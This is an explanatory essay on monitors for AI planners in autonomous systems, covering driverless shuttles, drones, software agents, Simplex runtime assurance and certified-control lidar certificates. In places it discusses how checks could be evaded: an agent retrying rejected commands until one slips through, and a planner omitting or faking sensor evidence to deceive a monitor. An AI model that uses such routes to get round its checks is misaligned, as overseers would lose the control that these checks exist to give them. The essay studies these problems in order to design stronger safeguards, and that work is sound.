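# Who monitors the monitor: human and automated oversight of AI planners in layered autonomous systems

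## Planners, monitors and overseers in an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, warehouse robots and software agents that operate a computer for their users. Many of these systems have two layers. A planner chooses what to do next, and a monitor checks the planner's proposed actions, or their effects, and can raise an alarm, block an action or hand over control. An overseer outside these layers supervises the planner, the monitor or both, and may be a person, another AI system or an institution. The planner is now often a learned system, which its developers trained on data instead of writing out its rules, and nobody can fully trace how it arrives at a given action. The monitor is meant to keep the system safe despite this.

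### The control loop

Nearly every autonomous system repeats the same loop, often many times a second. Sensors collect data, perception software uses the data to build a world model (the system's estimate of its surroundings), the planner uses the world model to choose an action, and motors, brakes or program calls carry it out. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, divide the world model into a local model and a domain model. The local model describes the present scene, including where the road runs, what is on it, and what other road users seem to intend. The domain model describes how such things behave, including braking physics, tire friction and human reaction times. The planner predicts what each candidate action would lead to by running the local model forward according to the domain model.

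A monitor can check the sensor data or the world model before the planner uses them. More often, it checks the planner's output before it reaches the brakes, or checks the effects afterwards. An overseer usually works outside the control loop and on a slower timescale, like a remote operator who answers alarms or an authority that decides whether the vehicle may run.

In a driverless shuttle bus, a neural network could plan the speed and steering while a separate monitor compares the shuttle's stopping distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. The monitor brakes when the obstacle is no farther away than the stopping distance. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison as its example of a requirement that engineers can implement directly from laser scanner data. At 8 meters per second, with half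 a second of delay and braking at 4 meters per second squared, the shuttle needs 8 × 0.5 + 8²/(2 × 4) = 12 meters to stop. The calculation uses nothing from the neural network, so the result would be the same if a person were driving or the controls were set at random.

A software agent that repairs faults on a company's servers works in the same loop as the shuttle, with file listings and program output in place of sensors. The agent, a language model, proposes commands, and a checker inspects each one before it runs, rejecting, for example, any command that deletes files outside a working folder. Waiting usually does little harm here, since a command that never runs mostly leaves things as they were, while a shuttle that halts in a junction is itself a hazard. But the checker's rule is much harder to write, because there is no formula for whether a command will do damage, as there is for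 stopping distance. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) points out that for agents that do general computer work, it is not easy to specify correctness or to check for it.

### What a monitor may do, and how it goes wrong

The weakest power a monitor can have is to raise an alarm, which protects nobody unless someone responds. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large airplanes, advises that a manufacturer relying on the crew's response should verify that the crew will recognize the warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time.

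A veto, which blocks the action, may be enough for the software agent. The shuttle is moving at 8 meters per second and cannot simply do nothing, so its monitor needs the power of takeover, which means handing control to a simpler backup controller that brakes to a stop. Takeover helps only while the shuttle is in the recovery region, the set of states from which the backup controller can still bring it to safety. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines the two powers. Its monitor predicts the vehicle's state several steps ahead, rejects the planner's command if any predicted state breaks a safety limit or makes the journey impossible to complete, and substitutes cautious lane-following at reduced speed. The planner in the current version follows fixed rules, so the design has not yet been tested with a learned one.

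One of the two ways a monitor can err is to miss a failure, letting a dangerous action or state pass. Code-as-Monitor, a system covered in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that control robots, turns each task's conditions into code that halts the robot when a condition is violated. It misses failures in which nothing visibly moves out of place. Automatic emergency brakes on ordinary cars have a similar gap. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which the brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. Some dangers involve no collision. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders, and a monitor that checks only for obstacles would have missed all of them.

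A false alarm is an intervention when there is no danger. A laser cannot tell a pedestrian from a moving car, and Ferreira and colleagues judge that stopping for every object it senses would be too conservative for a road vehicle. False alarms also affect planning, because the planner has to give up a safe, efficient maneuver for a worse one if the first is likely to set off an oversensitive emergency brake. Requiring 20 meters of clearance where physics requires 12 would reduce the shuttle's missed failures but cause many more false alarms. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so reducing both requires better information.

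Software agents pose a particular problem because they retry. Suppose the checker wrongly admits 5% of the harmful commands it receives, and the agent submits a variant after each rejection. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, calculate the chance that at least one variant gets through if all are harmful and the checker's errors are independent. It is 1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ after k tries, which is 40% for ten tries and 92% for fifty. This can happen even if the agent is not hostile. If the errors all coincide, retrying adds nothing, and if no two ever overlap, ten tries give 50%, so the 5% figure alone does not determine how safe the arrangement is. Wan and colleagues propose that the checker first fix the whole set of commands it would accept, and that the guarantee bound the probability that this set contains anything unsafe.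 The agent can then retry any number of times without weakening the guarantee, provided it has no other route to the machine.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether such a system is "safe" may be asking about the action, the planner's reasoning or the monitor, and the answers can differ. If the shuttle's network slows down because it has mistaken a shadow for a dog, the reasoning is bad but the action is harmless. Good reasoning that leads to a harmful action is worse, and it has occurred. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a bicycle, then as unknown, and its tracker never established where she was heading. A planner could reason flawlessly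 from a world model like that and still drive into her.

A braking monitor checks only the action and doesn't need to assess the network's reasoning to stop in time. A language model's fluent explanation of why its command is harmless is, at most, evidence about its reasoning. A checker that accepts the explanation instead of inspecting the command is therefore assessing the reasoning rather than the action.

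Engineers need separate evidence that the monitor works. If the shuttle's monitor has not intervened for a year, the planner may be excellent or the monitor may have failed, and the log looks the same either way. Even correctly written monitor code is inadequate if it implements the wrong rule. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which sets out a program for using large AI models in safety engineering, therefore requires every candidate monitor to be checked against the property it is meant to enforce before it enters service. That check also needs checking, as does each check after it, with no obvious end.

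### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Driving the shuttle and counting accidents can show whether it is safe at everyday levels of risk. Aviation standards are much stricter. US rules require that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and never result from a single fault. The FAA interprets "extremely improbable" as a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains this figure by dividing the objective for all the aircraft's systems together, one accident in 10 million hours, among about a hundred failure conditions.

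Road vehicles may need a similar level of safety. The United States has a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 30 miles per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby think it plausible that the public will want driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer. The resulting rates would fall on either side of the aviation figure.

If a system has run for n hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50–50. One way to derive this is to treat every constant failure rate λ as equally likely initially. A system with rate λ survives n hours with probability e^(−λn), so a record without failures makes low rates more likely. Averaging over the updated distribution of rates gives a probability of n/(n + t) for surviving t more hours, which is one half when t = n and one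 in eleven when t = 10n. Establishing a 50% chance that a system will run for a billion hours without failing therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, which would take around 115,000 years with one vehicle and more than a century with a fleet of a thousand.

Fixing faults as they appear can take impractically long to make a system reliable enough, even if the improvement follows a steady trend. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, extrapolated such a trend from an earlier experiment's data. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six versions. On that trend, the program would meet an aviation-grade target after 23 repairs, but waiting for the twenty-third fault to appear would take about 340,000 years. Simulation can run faster than road testing, but it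 has to reproduce real conditions in their real proportions and judge correctly whether the system passed, so much of the uncertainty about the system becomes uncertainty about the simulator.

Airliners can still be certified because testing is not the only evidence. Engineers also examine the design until they have good reason to think it contains few faults or none. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called conservative Bayesian inference, in which someone who is already 95% confident that a system has no faults can take n hours without a failure as grounds to expect another 10n. Testing for 10,000 hours then covers a first year of 100,000 hours in service, and that year's record supports the next. A learned planner doesn't allow the initial confidence this method requires, since nobody can read through millions of numerical weights and conclude that they contain no faults. Each retraining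 also produces a new planner, and engineers can only assume that the old test hours apply to it.

### Guarding the AI or trusting it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two responses. In the dependability perspective, engineers treat the AI as untrusted and rest the safety claim on simpler components around it, which they understand almost completely. In the trustworthiness perspective, they seek confidence in the AI itself through careful training, fine-tuning, built-in guardrails and automated examination. These are the ends of a spectrum, and a design's place on it depends on how much of the safety argument relies on the AI behaving well.

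The dependability case is strongest for a rule like a geofence, a boundary in the air that a drone must not cross. An ordinary navigation system detects the approach to the boundary and an ordinary guidance system turns the drone back, so keeping the drone inside doesn't depend on how well the learned pilot performs. The owner can also retrain or replace the planner without redoing the safety argument, a benefit central to the work of Wan and colleagues. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* reports some experimental support from Safety Chip, a separate component that enforced rules on a four-legged Spot robot after experts had checked the formulas. The robot stayed safe as the number of rules grew, but not when the same planner had the rules written into its prompt instead. One software modernizer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) said, "I don't trust AI at all,"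 and relied on human validation, risk assessment and quality gates for trust.

Where simple monitors are not enough, the system needs trustworthy perception. Better perception detects hazards earlier, so a vehicle can slow down gently instead of making an emergency stop. On an open road, that perception has to come from machine learning, which is hard to prove trustworthy. Techniques that guarantee a network's stability under small changes to its input have so far scaled only to relatively simple systems, and they don't guarantee that its output is accurate.

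Bloomfield and Rushby grant in their long report that both perspectives have merit. They are harsher in their 2025 position paper, where they call "aligning" opaque AI an intractable problem and urge developers to stop trying. Yet in the same paper they expect that checking an AI's output will often take more AI, and they want those AI checkers to be demonstrably more reliable than the systems they check. Demonstrating that means gaining confidence in a learned component, which is the other camp's goal. A checker's job is narrower than a planner's, which may make the demonstration feasible, but the difference between the two jobs is one of degree.

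The shuttle's route determines whether its braking monitor needs a learned part. On a fenced track of its own, the monitor can brake for anything the laser detects, so it needs no learned part. On a street with cyclists and parked vans, the same rule would keep the shuttle stopped for much of the day. The monitor then needs a learned detector to tell a pedestrian from a passing car, and the safety argument has to include that detector.

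## Checking actions against a safe region

A monitor that brakes the shuttle before it runs out of stopping distance is a simple case of the Simplex architecture. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, trace the idea to engineers who wanted to test new, complicated controllers on machines that must not fail. They kept a simple, well-understood controller on board and switched to it before the new one could do damage. Simplex also suits learned planners. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* uses it as the runtime layer because realistic learned systems still cannot be completely verified.

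### Two regions and a switching rule

A Simplex system has an untrusted planner, a verified backup controller, and a monitor that selects which of the two operates the motor and brakes. The backup controller usually does something simple, like braking in a straight line, so that engineers can prove what it will do.

The switching depends on two regions, the safe set and the recovery region. The safe set contains every state in which nothing bad is happening. For the shuttle, a state is a position and a speed, and the safe set is every state in which the shuttle isn't touching anything. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, defines the recovery region as the largest set of safe states that the system never leaves while the backup controller is in charge. If the backup controller brakes at a constant rate b, a vehicle at speed v is in the recovery region when its braking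 distance, v²/(2b), is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

Suppose the shuttle is moving at 10 meters per second, it can brake at 5 meters per second squared, and a parked van is 5 meters ahead. The shuttle hasn't touched the van, so it is still in the safe set. But it needs 10 meters to stop, so it has left the recovery region and braking can no longer prevent the crash. A monitor that waited until the shuttle reached the edge of the safe set would brake too late.

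At each check, the monitor therefore works out which states the system could reach before the backup controller could next take effect. If all of them are in the recovery region, the planner keeps control. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over immediately. In some designs, the monitor predicts the effect of the command the planner has issued. Other designs allow for any command the planner could issue, which is more cautious but works even if the monitor never receives the command.

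### Why the proof ignores the planner

The safety proof shows, by induction over successive checks, that a shuttle that starts in the recovery region stays there for as long as it runs. Suppose the shuttle is in the region at one check. If the monitor leaves the planner in charge, every state the shuttle could reach before the backup controller can next act is also in the region. If the monitor hands over to the backup controller, that controller keeps the shuttle in the region, because that is how engineers define the region. In both cases, the shuttle is still in the region at the next check and has passed through no unsafe state on the way.

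Nothing in this argument depends on how the planner chooses its actions, but it does have premises:

- The system starts inside the recovery region.
- The backup controller keeps the real machine inside that region, on real roads with real tires.
- The monitor's prediction covers everything the planner and the surroundings could do before the backup controller can act.
- The monitor's estimate of the current state is accurate to within a known margin.
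- The check runs on time, the switch works, and the planner has no way around it.
- The safe set excludes every state that is actually dangerous.

Several groups have formalized the argument. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues prove a version for periodic software in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots. Their monitor checks two periods ahead, because one period can pass before the next check and another before the backup controller issues its first command. At NASA, Slagel, White and colleagues used a proof-checking program to verify the general argument in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, treating the planner as a black box. An engineer who uses their framework has to prove only that the system starts in an acceptable state, that a monitored run of the planner always ends in a safe state the backup controller can handle, and that the backup controller keeps the system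 safe from there.

The safety proof relies on strong assumptions about the system's state and surroundings. Desai and colleagues tested their framework on a surveillance drone, and assumed that its position estimates were trustworthy, that every obstacle was stationary and already on the map, and that there was no wind. The proof does not guarantee safety if a faulty sensor gives both the planner and the monitor wrong information.

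Nesti and colleagues addressed the premise about timing and bypassing. Neural networks usually run under large operating systems such as Linux, which have variable response times and many vulnerabilities. The researchers split one chip into two isolated parts. One ran the network, while the other ran the monitor and backup controller and controlled the sensors and motors. If the network crashes, runs late or is compromised, the backup controller can still act. They tested the design on a pendulum that needs constant balancing and on a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. In both cases, switching to the backup controller prevented faults that the network would have caused.

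### The braking threshold

For the shuttle, the rule reduces to one distance. The shuttle is again moving at 10 meters per second. It can brake at 5 meters per second squared and accelerate at up to 2 meters per second squared. The time between checks and the delay before the brakes take effect add up to 0.3 seconds. If the monitor lets the planner continue now, then in the worst case the shuttle accelerates toward the obstacle for that long before braking can begin.

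In those 0.3 seconds the shuttle covers 10 × 0.3 + ½ × 2 × 0.3² = 3.09 meters and reaches 10.6 meters per second. Braking from that speed takes another 10.6²/(2 × 5) = 11.24 meters. The monitor must therefore brake when less than about 14.3 meters is clear. In general, with speed v, delay T, worst-case acceleration a and braking b, the threshold is

vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b).

Leaving out the delay would give 10 meters, and the shuttle would hit things. Slagel and colleagues ran into the same issue in their example of a vehicle approaching a wall. They discovered the limit on the time between checks while trying to prove the vehicle safe.

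The threshold depends most on how hard the shuttle can brake. On a wet road that allows braking at only 3 meters per second squared, it rises from 14.3 to 21.8 meters. A monitor that still used the dry-road figure could let the shuttle reach the obstacle at 6.7 meters per second, about 15 miles per hour, even if its code ran as written. Using 21.8 meters in all weather would avoid that, but on dry days the shuttle would brake for obstacles 7.5 meters farther away than necessary. Doubling the worst-case acceleration to 4 meters per second squared adds only 1.4 meters to the threshold. The engineers can therefore be quite pessimistic about what the planner might do, but they need to know the tires and the road surface well.

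### Unverified backups and returning control

It is fairly easy to prove in advance that straight-line braking works, but much harder to prove that a controller will keep a group of aircraft apart. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. At each step the planner proposes one command, and the backup controller extends it into a complete escape plan. For the shuttle, the plan might be to accelerate for a tenth of a second and then brake to a stop. The monitor simulates the plan, allowing for disturbances. If the plan keeps the shuttle safe indefinitely, the monitor stores it and carries out the planner's command. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the monitor discards the plan and carries out the next command from the one it stored earlier.

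The induction now applies to the stored plan. The system starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe one, so there is always a safe plan to follow. Both controllers can be wrong without endangering the system. In a case study with F-16 fighters, neural networks caused a collision when they flew the aircraft directly. With the checks in place, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that resembled a roundabout.

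This flexibility requires the monitor to have an accurate model of the machine and enough computing power to test plans as they arrive. Each plan must also end in a maneuver that stays safe indefinitely. A drone can land, but a fast airplane can't stop, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest having the aircraft fly in non-intersecting circles until a person steps in.

In the traditional design, the backup controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over. Returning control to the planner whenever the clear distance exceeds the braking threshold would do so too soon. If the shuttle brakes for one second from 10 meters per second with 14.3 meters clear, it slows to 5 meters per second and has 6.8 meters left. The threshold at that speed is only 4.7 meters, so the planner would regain control and could accelerate, which would trigger the brakes again. The passengers would be safe, but the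 shuttle would lurch repeatedly as it approached the obstacle.

Phan and colleagues avoid this in Neural Simplex by making the condition for returning control to the planner stricter than the condition for letting it keep control. The monitor either simulates the planner for a number of steps and returns control only if no new intervention would follow, or waits until the system is well away from the switching boundary. While the backup controller is in control, the planner keeps proposing commands. These are not carried out, but a training program uses them to correct the planner.

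They also found that how a monitor corrects a planner during training affects how safely the planner acts on its own. They trained neural networks to balance a pendulum in two ways. In one, a filter replaced each dangerous command with a safe one from the backup controller, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network's own dangerous command went into the training data with a heavy penalty, and the backup controller brought the attempt to a safe end. They then tested the networks from 1,000 starting positions, without any help. The networks trained with the filter issued a dangerous command every time, on average after about 15 of a possible 500 steps. The penalized networks never did, which suggests that a planner may come to depend on a monitor that silently repairs its mistakes.

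### Never this, but not eventually that

A monitor that rejected every new plan would satisfy the safety proof, but the shuttle would never leave the depot. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which shows that the planner keeps full control if its commands always leave an escape, the backup controller always finds one, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Unlike the safety proof, this theorem depends on a good planner.

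The difference reflects a general limit on monitoring. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a mechanism that watches a system run and stops it when necessary can enforce only safety properties, which state that something never happens. If the shuttle must never touch a pedestrian, any violation occurs at a definite moment, and the monitor can act before it. A liveness property states that something eventually happens, for example that the shuttle reaches the station. However late the shuttle is, it might still arrive, so the monitor can never detect a violation while the shuttle is running, and stopping the shuttle would prevent it from arriving.

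Adding a deadline doesn't solve this. "The shuttle arrives within 20 minutes" is technically a safety property, since it fails at a definite moment, but the monitor can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines Schneider's result by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

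A monitor that can substitute actions has somewhat more power than one that can only halt the system. Desai and colleagues require their backup controller to eventually bring the drone to a state where the planner can safely resume, which is a liveness property. But engineers establish this property in advance with a proof about the backup controller, rather than through monitoring.

A monitor also cannot enforce a rule that a software agent's messages must not leak a secret. Whether they leak it depends on what the agent would have sent if the secret had been different, and no single run shows that. The monitor can instead forbid the agent to open the secret file, which is stricter than necessary but enforceable.

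### A drone inside a fence

A geofenced drone meets the premises about as well as any system can, because the boundary doesn't move and the error of a conventional navigation system is known. A fixed-wing drone flying at 20 meters per second needs about 41 meters to turn away from a fence straight ahead in a 45-degree bank. If a wind of 5 meters per second is blowing toward the fence, it needs about 58 meters because it drifts during the turn. Engineers set the threshold by adding allowances for delay and position error to this distance.

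Unmanned aircraft also have a standard for this kind of design, ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, better known as F3269. The current edition, F3269-21, dates from July 2021 and replaced one from 2017. It describes a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions, and an input manager that checks incoming data for consistency before the other parts use it. The standard requires evidence of rigorous development for all of these parts, but not for the "complex function" they guard, such as a machine-learning autopilot.

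The ASTM standard separates the limit the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts, much as the shuttle's monitor acts at 14.3 meters to prevent a collision at zero. Crossing the limit counts as a failure of the whole arrangement, even if the autopilot caused it. The arrangement covers only conditions in which the monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. The standard is a framework for writing requirements, so following it doesn't certify an aircraft. When it was written, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with such functions.

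In recent flight tests, AI agents have done much more than stay inside a boundary. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew AI agents on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Using live data from an infrared sensor, the agents completed 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights. *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a parallel program put another company's agent on the aircraft and tested safety protocols meant to keep autonomous systems within limits set by the operator. The 27 intercepts are evidence that the planners were capable, but evidence that the limits work would have to come from occasions when an agent tried to exceed them.

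### A car in traffic

The braking formula still holds on a road, but the gap the monitor should require depends on what is ahead and how it is moving. If the object ahead of the shuttle is a car driving away at 10 meters per second that can brake at no more than 8 meters per second squared, the car will travel at least another 6.25 meters before it stops, so the shuttle needs a gap of only about 8.1 meters. If the object is a car approaching at the same speed without braking, it covers 24 meters in the time the shuttle takes to stop. The shuttle then needs a gap of about 38.5 meters to stop before the car reaches it, and the car still hits the stationary shuttle afterward.

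If the monitor has to allow for anything other road users could physically do, the recovery region is nearly empty. Oncoming cars on an ordinary two-lane road pass within a couple of meters, and any of them could swerve. The monitor therefore has to assume limits on how others will behave, which depend on what each one is. A parked van will probably stay where it is, but a child beside it may step away. Radar can measure an object's speed, but telling the child from a signpost requires learned perception.

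Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guards use no AI for perception or action, and "unassuredly guarded" if its guards depend on AI. The drone belongs in the first group and the car in the second. Conventional software can check the car's actions against a world model, but the check is worth little if the model is wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby also consider an argument that a simple guard could be enough. Dangerous situations arise in countless ways, but in the last second there are only a few possible responses, essentially braking or swerving, so the guard may not need to understand how the danger arose. This assumes that the guard can recognize the last second and choose the right response. Emergency braking is designed for forward collisions, which are only some of the cases. One US study they cite sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37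 categories, and self-driving cars may fail in ways that people don't. A rule simple enough to verify is likely to brake too often or miss too many dangerous situations.

As a compromise, they propose layers like those of a nuclear power plant, where a control system runs the reactor, a limitation system steps in when the reactor strays, and a shutdown system is the last resort. A car could have a learned planner, a separate learned system concerned only with safety, and conventional emergency braking. The middle layer would make emergency stops rare enough for passengers to tolerate. But it would not let engineers prove more about the car's safety, which still depends on learned perception for any hazard that the emergency brakes can't detect.

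### A monitor that worked as specified

On May 12, 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 from Boston to Miami, stalled at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach. It rolled violently from side to side and fell more than 3,000 feet, seriously injuring one passenger. While the pilots were trying to recover, their main flight displays went blank for two to three seconds, "when the situation was at its gravest," according to the first officer.

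The cause was a monitor in the computers behind the displays. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board to the FAA, explains that these computers checked incoming flight data for signs of error. If the roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees per second, for example, the computers reset and tested themselves to check whether the data were reliable. Airliners almost never roll that fast, so in normal flight such a reading probably does mean a fault. But Flight 903 really was rolling that fast, so the rule produced a false alarm in the kind of emergency in which pilots most need their instruments.

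The NTSB (1997) blamed the crew, not the monitor, for letting the airspeed drop and using the wrong recovery technique. But losing the displays made recovery harder, and the Board asked for a software change so that an upset would no longer trigger a reset. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, point out that the monitor correctly detected the condition it was built to detect, but that condition was a poor proxy for faulty data. A formal proof would have shown that the code met its specification, but would not have prevented the reset.

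Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the monitored properties from the system's safety case, the structured argument that it is safe, instead of from component requirements. Their example is an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005 because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored for low fuel, but the warning computer discarded its warnings unless both fuel-control computers had failed. One of those computers was still classed as working even though its commands no longer reached the pumps. A monitor that checked whether fuel was properly distributed among the tanks could have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight.

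## Requiring the planner to supply evidence

On an ordinary street, a monitor has to know what is on the road before it can judge an action, and working that out is harder than controlling the car. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *Certified Control* that a conventional monitor can't be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive at once, although a car needs all three. A verifiable monitor is small and simple enough for engineers to prove it correct or test it exhaustively. A tolerant monitor raises few false alarms because it intervenes only when the planner's action is dangerous. A sensitive monitor misses few failures across a wide range of ordinary conditions, and it prevents the crashes it can rather than only softening them.

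### The three-way conflict

A monitor can have any two of the properties. One that never lets the car move is verifiable and sensitive, and one that never intervenes is verifiable and tolerant. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules about safe distances and right of way, can be tolerant and sensitive, but it relies on the car's full perception system, which is probably too complex to verify.

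The argument that no conventional monitor has all three is that a monitor needs a sophisticated interpretation of the sensor data to avoid both false alarms and missed failures. It can take the planner's interpretation, as Simplex designs do, but then the planner's perception software becomes part of the trusted base. Or it can interpret the data itself, but then engineers have to verify its perception. They can't do that with large neural networks, partly because proof tools don't scale to them and partly because there is no specification to verify them against. Developers use machine learning for perception precisely because nobody can write down the correct output for every input.

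Falling snow causes the same conflict without a neural network. A laser scanner, or lidar, measures distance by reflecting pulses off objects, and in a snowstorm some pulses reflect off flakes just in front of the car. Suppose a simple monitor brakes when more than a certain share of the readings come from within the stopping distance. If snow over an empty road produces 15% of the readings and a motorcycle in clear weather produces 8%, any threshold high enough to prevent needless braking in snow would let the car hit the motorcycle. A program could separate the two, because snowflakes are scattered and a motorcycle's reflections are bunched together, but engineers would then have to verify the monitor's snow filter too.

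Jackson and colleagues offer this as an informal argument and say only that the conflict "seems" unavoidable. The argument is weaker for filtering snow than for detecting pedestrians in camera images. The snow-filtering software in their own experiment came to about 2,200 lines including libraries, and engineers have verified seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines, although that took 25 to 30 person-years. Verifying a snow filter would therefore take a lot of work but be possible. More effort wouldn't solve the problem for a network that detects pedestrians, because there is still no specification to verify it against.

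### A certificate made of laser readings

Jackson and colleagues' solution, certified control, gives the monitor an alternative to trusting the planner's perception or doing its own. With each proposed action, the planner supplies a certificate containing the action, some sensor readings that support it and, if necessary, an interpretation, such as where the lane lines are. The planner can choose which readings to include, but it can't alter or invent any because the sensor signs each one cryptographically. A small checker tests whether the readings support the action, using an argument that engineers worked out when they designed the system. If the test fails, the monitor blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one.

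In the main example, the planner proposes to continue straight ahead and submits lidar points as evidence that the lane is clear. Each point shows that a pulse traveled in a straight line from the scanner to that point without hitting anything on the way. If enough of these lines pass close enough together, nothing large can be between them.

The monitor makes three checks. The distance check requires every point to be at least the stopping distance away. The spread check requires the points to span the full width of the lane and the full height of the space the vehicle will pass through. The density check limits the horizontal and vertical gaps between neighboring points.

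The points lie at different distances, so the monitor projects them onto an imaginary upright screen at the stopping distance and checks their spread and density there. For the shuttle at 10 meters per second, the screen is 14.3 meters ahead. A point 30 meters ahead and 1 meter to the right appears on the screen 0.48 meters to the right (1 × 14.3/30).

Suppose the density check allows horizontal gaps of up to 0.2 meters, and a box half a meter wide stands 10 meters ahead. On the screen, the box covers a width of 0.5 × 14.3/10 = 0.72 meters. If neighboring points are at most 0.2 meters apart, some of them must fall within that width. The pulses that produced them hit the box, so their distance is 10 meters and the distance check fails. If the planner leaves these points out, the gap is at least 0.72 meters and the density check fails. One of the checks fails whether the planner mistook the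 box for snow or was trying to deceive the monitor.

Snow usually passes because it leaves only small gaps. If the pulses are 0.05 meters apart on the screen, the planner can leave out three neighboring points and create a gap of only 0.2 meters. In a whiteout, the planner may have no valid certificate, and then the car has to stop.

The checker doesn't decide what is snow, so a bad snow filter can't cause it to miss an obstacle of the size it checks for. But a bad filter can cause false alarms. If the planner leaves snowflakes in the certificate, or has a bug that prevents it from producing a good one, the monitor intervenes even when the road is clear. Jackson and colleagues think it is reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but admit this is harder to defend when stopping is risky, as it would be for the shuttle in a junction.

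### Confetti and plastic cables

Jackson and colleagues built the system on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car with a lidar scanner, a camera and a Linux computer. They simulated snow by dropping confetti-like paper in front of the car. The planner removed lidar points that had unusually few neighbors, and the monitor accepted the certificate when there was enough clear space beyond the confetti.

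They then altered the planner so that it wrongly filtered out thin but significant obstacles, and used plastic cables to represent fallen branches. The certificates now had gaps where the cables were, so the horizontal density check failed and the monitor prevented the car from continuing. These tests showed that the design can work, but they weren't meant to measure how often it makes mistakes in real snow or traffic.

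The monitor had 32 lines of code and the planner's side had 2,162, almost 70 times as many. Two general-purpose libraries made up 2,064 of those lines, and only 98 were written to generate certificates. Counting the libraries is fair because a conventional monitor with the same filter would have to rely on them. But the ratio depends heavily on which libraries the programmer used, and a real car's perception software would be far larger.

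Small changes to the certificate also simplified the monitor. In the first version, the planner submitted its points unsorted, so the monitor had to sort them, which made Python's sorting function part of the trusted base. In the second version, the planner has to submit them in order, so the monitor only has to check neighboring points, and proving it correct became nearly trivial.

The researchers proved by hand that this second version accepts only certificates that meet the specification. They also had to show that meeting the specification means the road is clear. The central step is a lemma about points on a line: if the first and last points are within a distance δ of the two ends, and no neighboring points are more than δ apart, then every segment longer than δ contains at least one point. They proved the lemma by hand and used the automated theorem prover Z3 to check it for rows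 of 3 to 99 points.

The version on the car differed slightly from the verified one, although it made the same checks. It also had no signatures, so a malicious planner could have faked readings. Timing experiments suggest signing is practical. Signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds with a secret shared between scanner and monitor, compared with half a second for RSA, a common public-key method.

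Camera certificates are less straightforward. For lane-keeping, the planner submits an image and its estimate of where the lane lines are. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart (12 feet on a US freeway), and matched to bright edges in the image. The monitor therefore has to process images, using thresholds that the planner supplies, and Jackson and colleagues didn't formally verify the image processing. Two parallel seams in the asphalt 12 feet apart might pass these checks.

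### What a valid certificate can miss

A lidar certificate covers only the size and shape of obstacles. A paper bag and a falling rock can block the same pulses, and the monitor would trigger a stop for both. The certificate also rules out only obstacles that exceed both the minimum width and the minimum height, so a tall, thin pole could go undetected, and so could a sloping one.

Objects lying across the road are a particular problem. Chow, Richmond and colleagues explain in an earlier version of *Certified Control* that their scanner had only sixteen rows of sensors, so its readings were much denser horizontally than vertically. Neighboring rows 2 degrees apart are half a meter apart at 14.3 meters, where a low log could lie between them, and a meter apart at twice that distance. The density check can't require smaller gaps than the scanner produces.

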